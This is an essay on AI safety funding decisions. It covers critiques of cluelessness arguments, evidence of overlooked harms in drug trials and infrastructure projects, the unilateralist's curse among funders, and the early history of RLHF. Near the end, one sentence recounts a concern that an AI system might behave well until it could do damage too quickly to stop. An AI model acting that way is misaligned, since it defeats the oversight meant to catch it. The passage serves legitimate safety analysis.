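In 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred (2026) reports in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* that it drew 76 entries. The judges gave several prizes but withheld a larger one of up to $50,000, because no entry had changed their minds significantly. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because one of the three judges was DiGiovanni and another was Jesse Clifton, who had left the Center on Long-Term Risk over similar doubts and whom DiGiovanni credits with key parts of the argument.

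Elliott Thornley, in a prize-winning essay for EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), argued that even people who accept imprecise probabilities can rule some options out. Suppose a funder considers two sets of probabilities reasonable. Project A is worth 10 under the first set and −6 under the second, project B is worth −6 and 10, and project C is worth 1 under both. Neither A nor B beats C under both sets. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 2 under both, so the funder has a reason to reject C.

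Thornley suggests choosing an option that is best under at least one set of probabilities. A top-ranked project could easily meet that standard and still be very harmful under another set. One of the judges made the same criticism, using the example of working for a relatively responsible AI company. That might be best under one set of probabilities but terrible under another that favours campaigning for a pause in AI development.

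Magnus Vinding, another prize-winner, objected that DiGiovanni's rule is all or nothing, because it makes a comparison indeterminate even when one option is better under every set of probabilities but one. Vinding proposed measuring how strongly the evidence favours an option. One such measure takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' possible values and divides it by half the combined width of the two ranges. Compared with doing nothing, an option worth between −4 and 12 scores 0.5, and one worth between 1 and 3 scores 2. The second option therefore ranks higher even though its midpoint is half as high. Ranking options this way would often move speculative winners down the list. One judge doubted that anyone could say where such ranges begin and end.

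A pseudonymous prize-winner defended "bottom-up bracketing", which means asking whether a choice would be better or worse for each person, setting aside the people for whom nobody can tell, and adding up the effects on the rest. A harm nobody has discovered has no known victims, so bracketing would largely preserve a ranking based on known effects. But it may not settle many real choices. According to one judge, donating for bed nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we can't tell which group matters more.

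Other people would ignore unawareness. One defence is to assume from the start that two actions picked at random seldom differ in value by more than one person's welfare could vary. Solid evidence, such as a trial of bed nets, then still changes an estimate, but a speculative argument about vast effects barely does. The defence is practical, since nobody could make a decision without some such assumption. In a ranking, the assumption would discount speculative benefits and harms alike, so the winner would lose its place only to a project with better evidence or because of a documented harm.

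However, an assumption can be useful without being true. DiGiovanni also notes that rejecting the argument doesn't tell people what to do instead. If the mistake was to count effects we are clueless about, funders should probably favour projects with near-term results. If the mistake was to refuse to make best guesses, they should include as many remote considerations as they can, which could lead them to choose a very different project.

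West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. An evaluator may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what they imply. In West's model, the evaluator can estimate how much unawareness remains and put a limit on it, and so decide when to stop deliberating. A funder could apply this to the leading option alone, which would take much less work than rethinking the whole list. It would help with harms that follow from known facts, such as a side effect noticeable after another week's thought, but not with harms that depend on facts nobody has yet.

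## Are harms examined less than benefits? Evidence from medicine and infrastructure

Whether overlooked benefits cancel overlooked harms depends partly on whether evaluators look equally hard for both. Nobody knows if evaluators of AI projects do. In medicine and infrastructure, people often measure results afterwards, so we can compare what evaluators looked for at the start with what happened.

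### Harms in trial reports

Researchers run trials to find out whether a treatment works, so they rarely omit that result, but they often leave out adverse events (bad outcomes during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused them). *Harms of massage in persons with cancer or receiving treatment for cancer*, a systematic review, found that 34 of 63 studies reported nothing about adverse events. Of the other 29, only four listed and defined the adverse events they had looked for. Massage may well be safe for these patients, but these studies are weak evidence that it is.

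Drug companies usually record adverse events, but many of the records never reach a journal. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 investigations of this problem. Some of these compared journal articles with unpublished reports of the same studies, such as those that companies write for regulators. In the median comparison, 46% of the published versions and 95% of the unpublished ones contained information on adverse events. In the eleven investigations that counted individual events, someone who read only the published versions would have missed between 43% and 100% of the events, with a median of 64%.

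Journal articles also omit serious harms. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared journal articles with public registry entries for 202 trials. The registry entries reported all serious adverse events for each treatment group in 99% of trials, compared with 63% for the articles. About 15% of the articles reported only statistically significant events, which leaves out most rare harms because a single trial seldom has enough cases to make them significant.

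Strictly speaking, these harms were examined, since somebody had recorded them. But a doctor who relies on the article will count them as zero, as if nobody had looked.

Missing events don't always make a treatment look safer than it is. If an article leaves out half the events in both the drug group and the placebo group, the drug's relative risk stays the same. Golder and colleagues found 20 analyses that pooled several studies with and without the unpublished data. Adding those data usually made the estimated risk more precise without changing its direction. In three analyses an increase in risk became statistically significant, and in one it stopped being significant. Golder and colleagues warn against concluding that unpublished data rarely matter, because 20 analyses are a tiny sample and rare events are hard to measure even with all the data. They add that investigators may be more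 likely to publish a comparison that reveals a large gap.

### Harms found after approval

Even a trial that reports everything can miss a harm that is rare or slow to appear. Most of the main trials behind US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge, a medical news site. If 500 patients in a trial take a drug that seriously injures one person in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that the trial includes no such injury. The benefit is easier to find because researchers choose the trial's size and length to detect it.

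*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 (32%) had had a safety event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) or an FDA safety communication. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval.

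The rate of these events was 3.8 times as high for psychiatric drugs as for other drugs. It was 2.2 times as high for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on more limited evidence, and 1.9 times as high for drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate, so speed alone doesn't explain the higher rates, though those drugs may have been easier to evaluate.

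*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) extended the sample to 560 drugs approved through 2019. The FDA had taken a safety action on 130 of them (23%) by the end of 2024. This figure may be lower partly because the newest drugs had been on sale for less time. A 2007 law had given the FDA more power to demand safety studies after approval. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to action fell from 3.1 years before the law took effect to 1.8 years after. Across all the drugs, however, the law made no statistically significant difference to the time to a first action.

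In the US, a drug can get "breakthrough" status if early results suggest that it is much better than existing treatments, so the status is roughly comparable to a high rank in a list of interventions. Among 260 drugs approved after the scheme began in 2013, breakthrough drugs had their first safety action about ten times sooner than others, after adjustment for other characteristics. One would expect this if promising drugs reach the market with more of their harms undiscovered. But breakthrough drugs may also go to sicker patients or get closer attention from doctors, and an early warning doesn't mean that a drug does more harm than good.

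The other result is that the first safety action took about eight times longer for rare-disease drugs. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports the researchers' explanation that problems are hard to detect when few people take a drug. A rare-disease drug with no recorded safety problems may therefore be no safer than a common drug with a warning.

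These figures depend on what people count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), but most of those actions were ordinary additions to the label, which Downing and colleagues didn't count in their 32%. By something close to their definition, the figure is at most 12 of 52, or 23%. In Europe, *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* found 53 new drugs with a safety communication or withdrawal in at least one of four countries, but regulators in all four had acted on only 17 of them.

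Japanese records show how many of the harms identified after drugs were approved had already been suspected. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* followed official risk plans for eight years after approval, during which the number of identified risks rose from 155 to 198. Of the 43 additions, 14 had been on the plans from the start as potential risks, and the other 29 were new entries. Nobody removed an identified risk in that time, so the lists may grow partly because adding a risk is easier than clearing a drug of one. Another Japanese survey, *Regulatory-required post-marketing database studies in Japan*, found that 81 of 85 such studies concerned safety and only five concerned effectiveness. Regulators do look harder for harms than for benefits at this stage, but patients are already taking the drug.

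Some searches for harms after a drug reaches the market find little. In *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea*, several of 24 required studies concluded that a drug was well tolerated or that its safety matched what was already known. None of the studies had a comparison group, so they could detect a strange new reaction but not a rise in a problem already common among the patients, such as heart attacks.

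Drug approvals may also rest on less evidence than before. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of studies supporting each new US drug has fallen steadily since 2016.

Harms found after approval rarely lead to a drug's withdrawal. Only three of the 222 drugs (1.4%) were withdrawn, and the share in the larger sample was the same. But the withdrawal rate may understate how often these harms outweigh a drug's benefits, because a drug can stay on sale for one group of patients after killing people in another, as two heart drugs did in 1989.

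### The drugs in the CAST trial

People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats, and those who do are about four times as likely to die. During the 1980s, doctors began prescribing encainide and flecainide, which suppress these beats very effectively, because they believed this would save lives. Earlier trials of similar drugs had not shown that it did. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs, according to manufacturers' estimates reported in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989). Doctors and the FDA knew that the drugs could worsen some rhythm problems, but according to Maloney, advertisements in medical journals had played this down.

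The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, against placebos. DeMets and Friedman describe its planning in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. A pilot study had confirmed that the drugs suppressed extra beats and had found no major toxicity. The investigators designed the main trial to detect a 30% fall in sudden deaths, with a statistical test only for benefit. They reasoned that the trial's purpose wasn't to prove harm and that its safety board would probably stop it before the evidence was strong enough to do so. Before the first patient enrolled, the board added a matching threshold for harm, though its members didn't expect to need it.

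In September 1988 the board saw that 19 of 571 patients in one group had died suddenly, compared with 3 of 576 in the other. The labels did not show which group had taken the drugs. With so few deaths, the board chose not to find out and planned to meet again in six months. By the following spring the difference was too large to ignore, and the investigators stopped both drugs after only 15% of the expected events. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo, so the drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5. The FDA did not withdraw either drug at that point. It left both approved for immediately life-threatening rhythm disorders, even though they had done far more harm than good in patients like those in the trial.

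Moricizine, which was less effective at suppressing extra beats, had shown a slight trend toward benefit, so the trial continued with that drug alone. In the first trial, every patient had taken an active drug during an opening period while doctors checked whether it worked for them, so nobody could tell whether the drugs had caused the deaths in that period. In the continued trial, the investigators gave half the patients a placebo for the first two weeks. The final count for those weeks was 17 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo.

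The basic mistake with the drugs tested in CAST was to treat fewer extra heartbeats as a sign of fewer deaths. Every drug that suppressed extra beats well looked beneficial, and further testing on the same measure would not have revealed the harm. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats best and were the first to show excess deaths. That order does not mean they were the most dangerous, because moricizine was harmful too and fewer patients had taken it in the first trial.

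In an earlier trial of lorcainide, a similar drug, nine of the 48 patients who took it had died, compared with one of 47 on placebo. Sensible Medicine's *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion* quotes one of the researchers, John Hampton, recalling that they put the difference down to chance. They were following the usual rule of being wary of differences in outcomes that nobody had specified in advance. The rule prevents many false alarms, but it leads researchers to discount harms if they specify only benefits in advance. The result stayed unpublished until someone remembered the study during a coffee break in 1993, according to Hampton's essay for the James Lind Library.

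Publishing the lorcainide data earlier might not have been enough. Chalmers (2015) notes that doctors kept using drugs of this kind even though reviews from the late 1980s, without the lorcainide data, had already shown that they were probably lethal.

CAST is famous because its result was so extreme, and it therefore can't be used to estimate how often accepted treatments kill. But it isn't unique. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, presents nine trials that found harm, eight of which ended early.

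### Projects that look best on paper

*Survival of the unfittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) argues that the infrastructure projects "made to look best on paper" have the largest cost overruns and benefit shortfalls, which is close to the claim about hidden harm.

Of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, nine out of ten cost more than planned, with average overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Flyvbjerg also compared forecast and actual traffic for 208 projects in 14 countries. Railways carried 51% fewer passengers than forecast, while roads carried 9.5% more vehicles. Neither cost nor traffic forecasts became more accurate over the decades the data covered.

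Some projects did more harm than good. The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France cost 80% more to build than planned and earned about half the expected revenue. A later evaluation concluded that the British economy would have been better off without it.

These figures show that estimates for large projects are often much too favourable, but they don't show whether the projects that looked best did worst. That would require comparing each project's forecast ranking with its result. Flyvbjerg argues that, other things being equal, a project looks better the more its promoters understate its costs and overstate its benefits, and that it will then fall short of its forecast by the same amount. This is the second step of the argument about hidden harm, and it has the same limit, since large real benefits can outweigh the exaggeration.

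The cause of the errors also matters. Optimism that all forecasters share may not change the ranking, but if some promoters deliberately misstate their figures, the least honest promoters' projects rank higher.

Flyvbjerg rejects honest error as the main explanation. Honest mistakes should be too high about as often as too low, as they roughly are for road traffic, but most of the other errors made the project look better. Flyvbjerg also doubts that unconscious optimism is enough to explain the errors, because professional forecasters should have learned from decades of overruns. That leaves deliberate misstatement by people competing for money.

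The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks because the data come from projects that somebody chose to build. If governments prefer projects with low cost estimates, the chosen ones will overrun on average even when every forecaster is honest and unbiased, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Interviews provide better evidence. One British planner said that planners often know a budget is too low, but find it hard to say so because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Consultants confirmed that appraisals often focused more on benefits than on costs, and said clients had asked for this. A study of US transit planning found similar behaviour. The interviews establish that some misstatement is deliberate, but not how much. In later work with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Flyvbjerg allowed for a grey area in which people sincerely believe whatever helps their project.

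Only part of this is evidence about unexamined harms. Forecasters do examine a railway's cost, though they estimate it badly. The interviews are more relevant because they describe people choosing to look harder at one side. The data cover construction costs and traffic, so they can't show how often planners overlooked other harms, such as damage to people living nearby.

### The Hiding Hand

In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), a study of 11 projects, Albert Hirschman argued that planners typically underestimate both how difficult a project will be and their own ability to deal with it. He thought they would never start if they foresaw the difficulties, but that once they are committed and in trouble, they turn out to be more inventive than they expected. Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand, because it hides the difficulties until people are ready to solve them.

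Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested Hirschman's account on 2,062 large projects in 104 countries. They calculated the ratio of actual to estimated cost and the ratio of actual to estimated benefit. A project fits the account if its benefit ratio is larger than its cost ratio. They had both ratios for only 327 projects, of which 22% fit.

The table shows their results for the larger categories. The last column gives the forecast ratio of benefits to costs at which a project with average errors would break even. It is a rough calculation added here from the two averages.

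| Project type | Actual ÷ estimated cost | Actual ÷ estimated benefit | Share that fit Hirschman | Forecast ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 18% | 2.2 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 17% | 2.1 |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 | 26% | 1.4 |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 38% | 1.4 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 25% | 1.3 |

The last column matters because the other 78% of projects weren't necessarily harmful. A road with forecast benefits of twice its cost could have average errors and still be well worth building, while a railway with the same forecast would be a net loss. The test shows that creativity seldom made up for the overruns, but not how many projects were a net loss.

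Denmark's crossing of the Great Belt strait includes one project of each kind. The road bridge cost 45% more than planned, but its benefits were 90% greater than planned, which fits the pattern Hirschman described. The rail tunnel cost 120% more than planned and was unviable before it opened, and revenue from the bridge helped pay for it.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein mostly measured benefits by traffic or power output in a project's first year, which might be too early for creative solutions to appear. They reply that projects with a poor first year also tended to do poorly later. *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg, 2018) answers three other critics, including Philipp Lepenies, who denied that the Hiding Hand was a testable theory, and Graham Room, who argued that the test left out a project's wider effects on development. Flyvbjerg replied to Lepenies that Hirschman had called the pattern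 typical, which is a claim about how often it occurs. In reply to Room, he cited a review of transport projects in which wider effects, where they existed, usually added only 10% to 20% to the benefits. Even an extra 20% would leave the average benefit ratio below the average cost ratio for every category in the table. But wider effects might matter more outside transport, such as for a country's first power plant.

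The third critic, Lavagnon Ika, reported the opposite result. Ika asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects they remembered, and found that both costs and benefits were disappointing in only 3%, while the Hiding Hand was four times as common. Flyvbjerg objects that people remember their projects too favorably, and that Ika counted four of the seven points on the rating scale as success and three as failure. The uneven scale can't explain much, since random answers would still rate 43% as failures. Biased memory is a more serious problem and a good reason to prefer the measured costs and traffic. Flyvbjerg accepts that the Hiding Hand occurs in about a fifth of projects.

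As an exception to the general pattern, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein cite small studies of US government regulations that found errors in both directions but no systematic bias. Some regulations turned out better than forecast because companies found unexpectedly cheap ways to comply. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein attribute the lack of bias partly to the analysts' technical skill, distance from politics and accountability to the public. If they are right, the neglect of harms depends on who does the analysis.

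### What carries over to AI strategy

These percentages don't carry over to AI strategies. Researchers found safety events for 32% of drugs only because the FDA kept monitoring them and published its findings. AI strategies have no comparable regulator, registry or placebo group. If a research programme or a treaty gradually caused harm, there might be no record of it, so a field with no known late harms could be either very safe or very poorly observed.

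The reasons for the neglect carry over better to AI safety. Drug trials are sized to detect the hoped-for benefit, and promoters of railways emphasise what will win funding. AI safety proposals also start from a hoped-for benefit, and applicants compete for grants. Many applicants can report progress only on an intermediate measure, such as how often a model behaves well in a test, and the drugs in CAST did very well on their intermediate measure. But many people in AI safety have jobs that involve thinking about harm, and a funder's staff may have no stake in any particular project, so they may be more like the analysts of US regulations than the promoters of a railway.

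The evidence therefore supports the second reading of the claim, that evaluators check attractive options too little for harm, but mainly where advocates supply the analysis or where harms are rare and slow to appear. It gives much less support to the third reading, that the winner is more likely to be harmful than the other options. The closest support for that reading comes from data on breakthrough drugs, but those data concern the timing of warnings.

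Overlooked harms could still make AI projects harmful on balance more often than they do drugs. A new drug has usually shown a benefit in trials before it goes on sale, and most of the harms found later are too small to outweigh that benefit. If Karnofsky is right that a typical AI safety project is about as likely to do harm as good, a much smaller overlooked harm could be enough to make many projects harmful on balance.

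## Selection by the most optimistic decision-maker

An AI safety project often needs only one willing funder, so a founder whom four funders have turned down can go to a fifth. If the fifth agrees, the project goes ahead on the judgment of the most optimistic funder. A drug company, by contrast, can't sell its drug in the United States unless it persuades the FDA.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model this kind of selection in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several people can each launch a project that affects everyone, and one launch is enough for it to go ahead. They all care only about the common good, and the project's true value doesn't depend on who launches it. Each person estimates that value with an independent error, and is as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it. Even so, if they all act on their own estimates,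 the group launches harmful projects too often, which is called the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose a project is truly worth −1, and five people judge it with an error spread of 1. A person thinks it beneficial only if their error is above 1, which has a 16% chance. All five correctly judge it harmful with a probability of 0.84⁵, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one of them launches it. In general, for a project with a true value of V and N people who could launch it:

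chance that someone launches it = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Here F(x) is the share of errors below x. For a project worth −1, the chance that at least one person launches it is about 50% with four people, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. Very bad projects are less likely to be launched, because mistaking them for good ones takes a larger error. In a group of five, at least one person would launch a project worth −3 less than 1% of the time.

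One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

By the same arithmetic, if any one of five people can block a project, they will block one with a true value of +1 in 58% of cases. Funders who agree to drop any project that one of them dislikes would therefore go from funding projects too often to blocking them too often.

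### Selecting an option or selecting a judge

The optimizer's curse and the unilateralist's curse both come from acting on the highest of several estimates, but they differ in what the estimates are about.

| | Optimizer's curse | Unilateralist's curse |
|---|---|---|
| What gets selected | One option out of many | One judge out of many |
| What makes it worse | More options | More people who can act alone |
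| Main remedies | Shrinkage, or a fresh test of the winner | Sharing judgments, deferring or voting |

A longer list of options makes the winner more overestimated but less likely to be harmful, because there are more good options to choose from. Extra judges add no options, and they make harm more likely. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, each funder's errors have a spread of 1, and a project goes ahead if any funder judges it beneficial. One funder launches 75% of the good projects and 25% of the harmful ones. Five funders launch over 99% of the good ones and 67% of the harmful ones, which raises the harmful share of launched projects from 25% to 40%.

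Shrinkage doesn't solve this problem. With a prior mean of zero, it makes a positive estimate smaller but leaves it positive, so the same people go ahead. It also leaves out the other judges' opinions, which, unlike the estimates for other options, are evidence about the project.

### When each funder has a list

Real funders usually choose from a list, so both kinds of selection happen. Suppose each of five funders can afford one project and picks its favourite from the same ten. One project is worth −1, and the other nine come from the pool just described. To be funded, the harmful project must look better than the other nine, as well as better than funding nothing. It comes first on a given funder's list only about 0.7% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the five funds it is at most 4%, compared with 58% when they judged it on its own.

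This protection depends on having good alternatives. If all ten projects are worth −1, the project a funder rates highest appears to be worth +0.54 on average. Each funder has an 82% chance of finding at least one project that looks beneficial, so at least one of the five will almost certainly fund a harmful project.

Even with good alternatives, the risk that someone funds a harmful project grows with the number of funders. The best-looking of ten options from this pool is harmful 9% of the time. If five funders choose from separate lists of this kind, there is a 38% chance that at least one of them funds a harmful project. Their grants are still good on average, so this matters mainly if one bad project could do more damage than the others do good.

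### Sharing, deferring and voting

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should act alone less often, until the group is no longer biased toward launching. They describe three ways to follow it.

One remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. If the five people average their estimates, the chance of launching the project worth −1 falls from 58% to about 1%. But sharing takes time, people may not know who else is considering the project, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. In one of the paper's scenarios, scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV must decide whether to publish, and they can't consult widely without revealing their discovery.

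Each person can also allow for the curse privately. Their decision to act matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case everyone else probably judged the project harmful. They should therefore require a higher estimate before acting. With true values and errors that both have a spread of 1, Bostrom and colleagues put the best threshold at 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Four people using a threshold of 1 launch a project worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% at a threshold of 0, and still launch one worth +1 about 94% of the time.

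*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse applies to people who naively follow their own impressions but not to fully rational people, a distinction that informal discussions overlook. Rational people can't always hold back either, because if everyone did, the others' inaction would give no evidence about the project. Instead, they should act on a favourable impression only some of the time. In the post's example, 15 people are deciding whether to publish a paper that is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and each person's impression is right 75% of the time. Each should act on a favourable impression only about 15% of the time.

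By the post's formulas, the group then publishes a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their impression. A majority vote would publish it only 2% of the time, so rationality helps a good deal, but talking to each other helps much more. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that people can do such calculations in practice, because human reasoning is limited and the value of a real project is seldom a simple number.

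The remaining way is to keep one's own opinion but let someone else decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would cut the chance of launching the project worth −1 from 58% to 16%. A majority vote would cut it to 3%. People can also defer to existing laws and customs, or create new procedures. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, which they did at the Asilomar Conference the following February.

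It isn't obvious who should vote. People who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who could launch it would lean in its favour. A wider vote would include people who may know less about the project.

Votes are also a poor way to deal with overlooked harms, because one evaluator with a specific finding should be able to change the minds of four who never looked, but would lose the vote. In the earlier model, an evaluator had a 60% chance of examining a harmful pathway and always recognised a real harm. Suppose five evaluators independently study a project that looks good but has such a pathway. At least one of them misses it 92% of the time, and a majority misses it 32% of the time. If they share their findings, the project gets through only when all five miss the harm, which happens 1% of the time.

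### Good projects with few supporters

The obvious objection to deference is that it can block good projects that most people dislike. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues accept that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have improved history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as a concession that history does not support the case against acting alone.

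The paper has three replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the larger number who failed. A vote that included outsiders might have favoured Ellsberg's leak. Earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them toward the right amount of independence, in which case the curse would do more harm now that science rewards originality. I find the last reply most useful because it implies that the right amount of deference depends on how hard it already is to act alone in a given field.

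Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, similarly argues that institutions can protect against the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on for further development, even if many others are also searching for one, because later stages exist to find such dangers. Entrepreneurs should likewise try ideas that most people think are worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious where society lacks such protection, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and expected future AI to fit all three categories. AI safety grants also lack the later stages that a drug goes through, which is a reason for more caution before making the first grant.

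An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) raises another worry, which is that conformity helps groups coordinate, including powerful groups that outsiders would prefer to see divided. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which any one boss could wreck by walking out.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

The 58% figure assumes independent errors. If the five people rely on the same report and make the same error, they all agree, and the chance that anyone launches the project worth −1 is only 16%. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also stop the remedies from working. A majority vote now goes wrong 16% of the time instead of 3%, and averaging the estimates also goes wrong 16% of the time.

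Agreement among the judges won't reveal whether they share an error. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and all five people judge it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that it is harmful is about 1 in 4,200. If they share one error, the chance is 16%, the same as for a single judge. To tell these cases apart, a funder would need to ask where each verdict came from. The 2013 paper does cite work showing that majority voting can tolerate some correlation.

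The same is true of overlooked harms. If all five evaluators use an analysis written by the project's advocates, and that analysis had a 60% chance of covering the harmful pathway, there is a 40% chance that all five miss the harm, and neither voting nor comparing notes reduces that chance.

### One yes in AI safety funding

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder that advises the donor Jaan Tallinn, mostly on AI safety, deliberately lets enthusiasts decide. Its evaluators, called recommenders, discuss the applications and state how much they would value funding each one. The process generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that all of them like. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders allocated $34.33 million this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established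 AI safety group, was recommended $1.6 million, nearly all of it by a panel of three. A simulated recommender that averaged everyone's views gave it nothing, though that may only mean that other projects ranked higher on average.

The fund also marks recommendations that some recommenders wanted to disown publicly. In 2025 these included $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, which at least two recommenders disendorsed, although the averaged recommender supported it. For the previous round, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, which more than one recommender disendorsed. That money came entirely from one panel of three. The announcements don't give the objectors' reasons, and a disendorsement isn't evidence that a project did harm.

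The fund's faster grants come closer to the model. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes about 40 people with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, each "individually free" to approve a grant. If all 40 independently judged a project worth −1 with an error spread of 1, at least one would almost certainly approve it. But they have limited budgets, probably don't all study every application, and are expected to tell each other what they decide. Later evaluators rate each grant, and a good rating increases the budget of the person who approved the grant. This discourages careless optimism, but the ratings are other people's opinions, which could contain the same mistakes, and they come after the project has the money.

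Founders can also take a rejected project elsewhere. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* describes projects that one funder rejected, many of which other funders later paid for. Several donors told a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund that they had backed a project because they were confident the fund would also back it, but more slowly. The manager found that the fund had already rejected some of these projects. The donors' support was not independent evidence for the projects, because it relied on a guess about the fund's opinion, which was wrong for the projects the fund had rejected.

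Stein-Perlman's advice in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* applies the lone optimist's reasoning to grants. If a project will go ahead only with your money, then nobody else wanted to fund it, and they may know something you don't. The remedy is usually to ask them. But funders often hold private information about applicants, and the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaker worries that if rejections were published, others would copy them. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post, someone at the funding platform Manifund estimated that it had consulted other funders on 2 of about 20 grants, and said it hadn't asked about the others mostly because it didn't want to bother them. Another commenter objected that private warnings would spread one person's judgment through the whole field. That is a good reason to share specific findings, such as faked data, more readily than general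 impressions of quality.

The Manifund commenter also questioned whether funders should worry much about bad grants. Manifold, a prediction-market site the commenter worked on, looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for money, and two funders turned it down, though another took the risk. The commenter used invented figures to show that the answer depends on how common and how large the benefits and harms are. If one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm and the rest do nothing, funding all of them gains 600 units, and a strict filter might reject the one project that does good. If two in 100 do 1,000 units of good and three do 1,000 units of harm, funding all of them loses 1,000. The commenter thought that the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm, but offered this as an intuition. Kokotajlo and Oprea, by contrast, argue that the worst projects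 may be as extreme as the best.

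## Three AI strategies and the harms later held against them

Hardly anyone has traced the effects of AI safety projects, so the Manifund commenter relied on intuition, and Kokotajlo and Oprea on general arguments. But three large strategies have attracted enough debate to make an attempt possible: training AI models on human feedback, founding AI companies led by people worried about safety, and restricting China's access to advanced chips. Influential people once ranked each near the top, and each now has critics who think it did harm.

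These cases can show why a harm didn't stop people from choosing an option. They may never have examined the harm, they may have examined it and judged it small, or they may have been unable to foresee it because nobody had the necessary facts yet. The cases can't show how often top-ranked options do harm, because they were selected for their alleged harms. To find that rate, someone would have to take every option that funders ranked highly in, say, 2017, add a sample of lower-ranked ones, and follow them all.

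### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers from a language model, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the first model to get high scores from the second. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors, recounts the history of RLHF and defends it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered substituting computer-generated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. An OpenAI team finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019.

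Christiano never expected simple RLHF to be enough for very capable systems. By 2015 he saw two difficulties. People can't easily judge whether an action will have good consequences, and a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to work on methods to address these problems. But most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments at all, so they had no interest in what might go wrong afterwards. A working version of RLHF would give them something to improve and show how it failed in practice.

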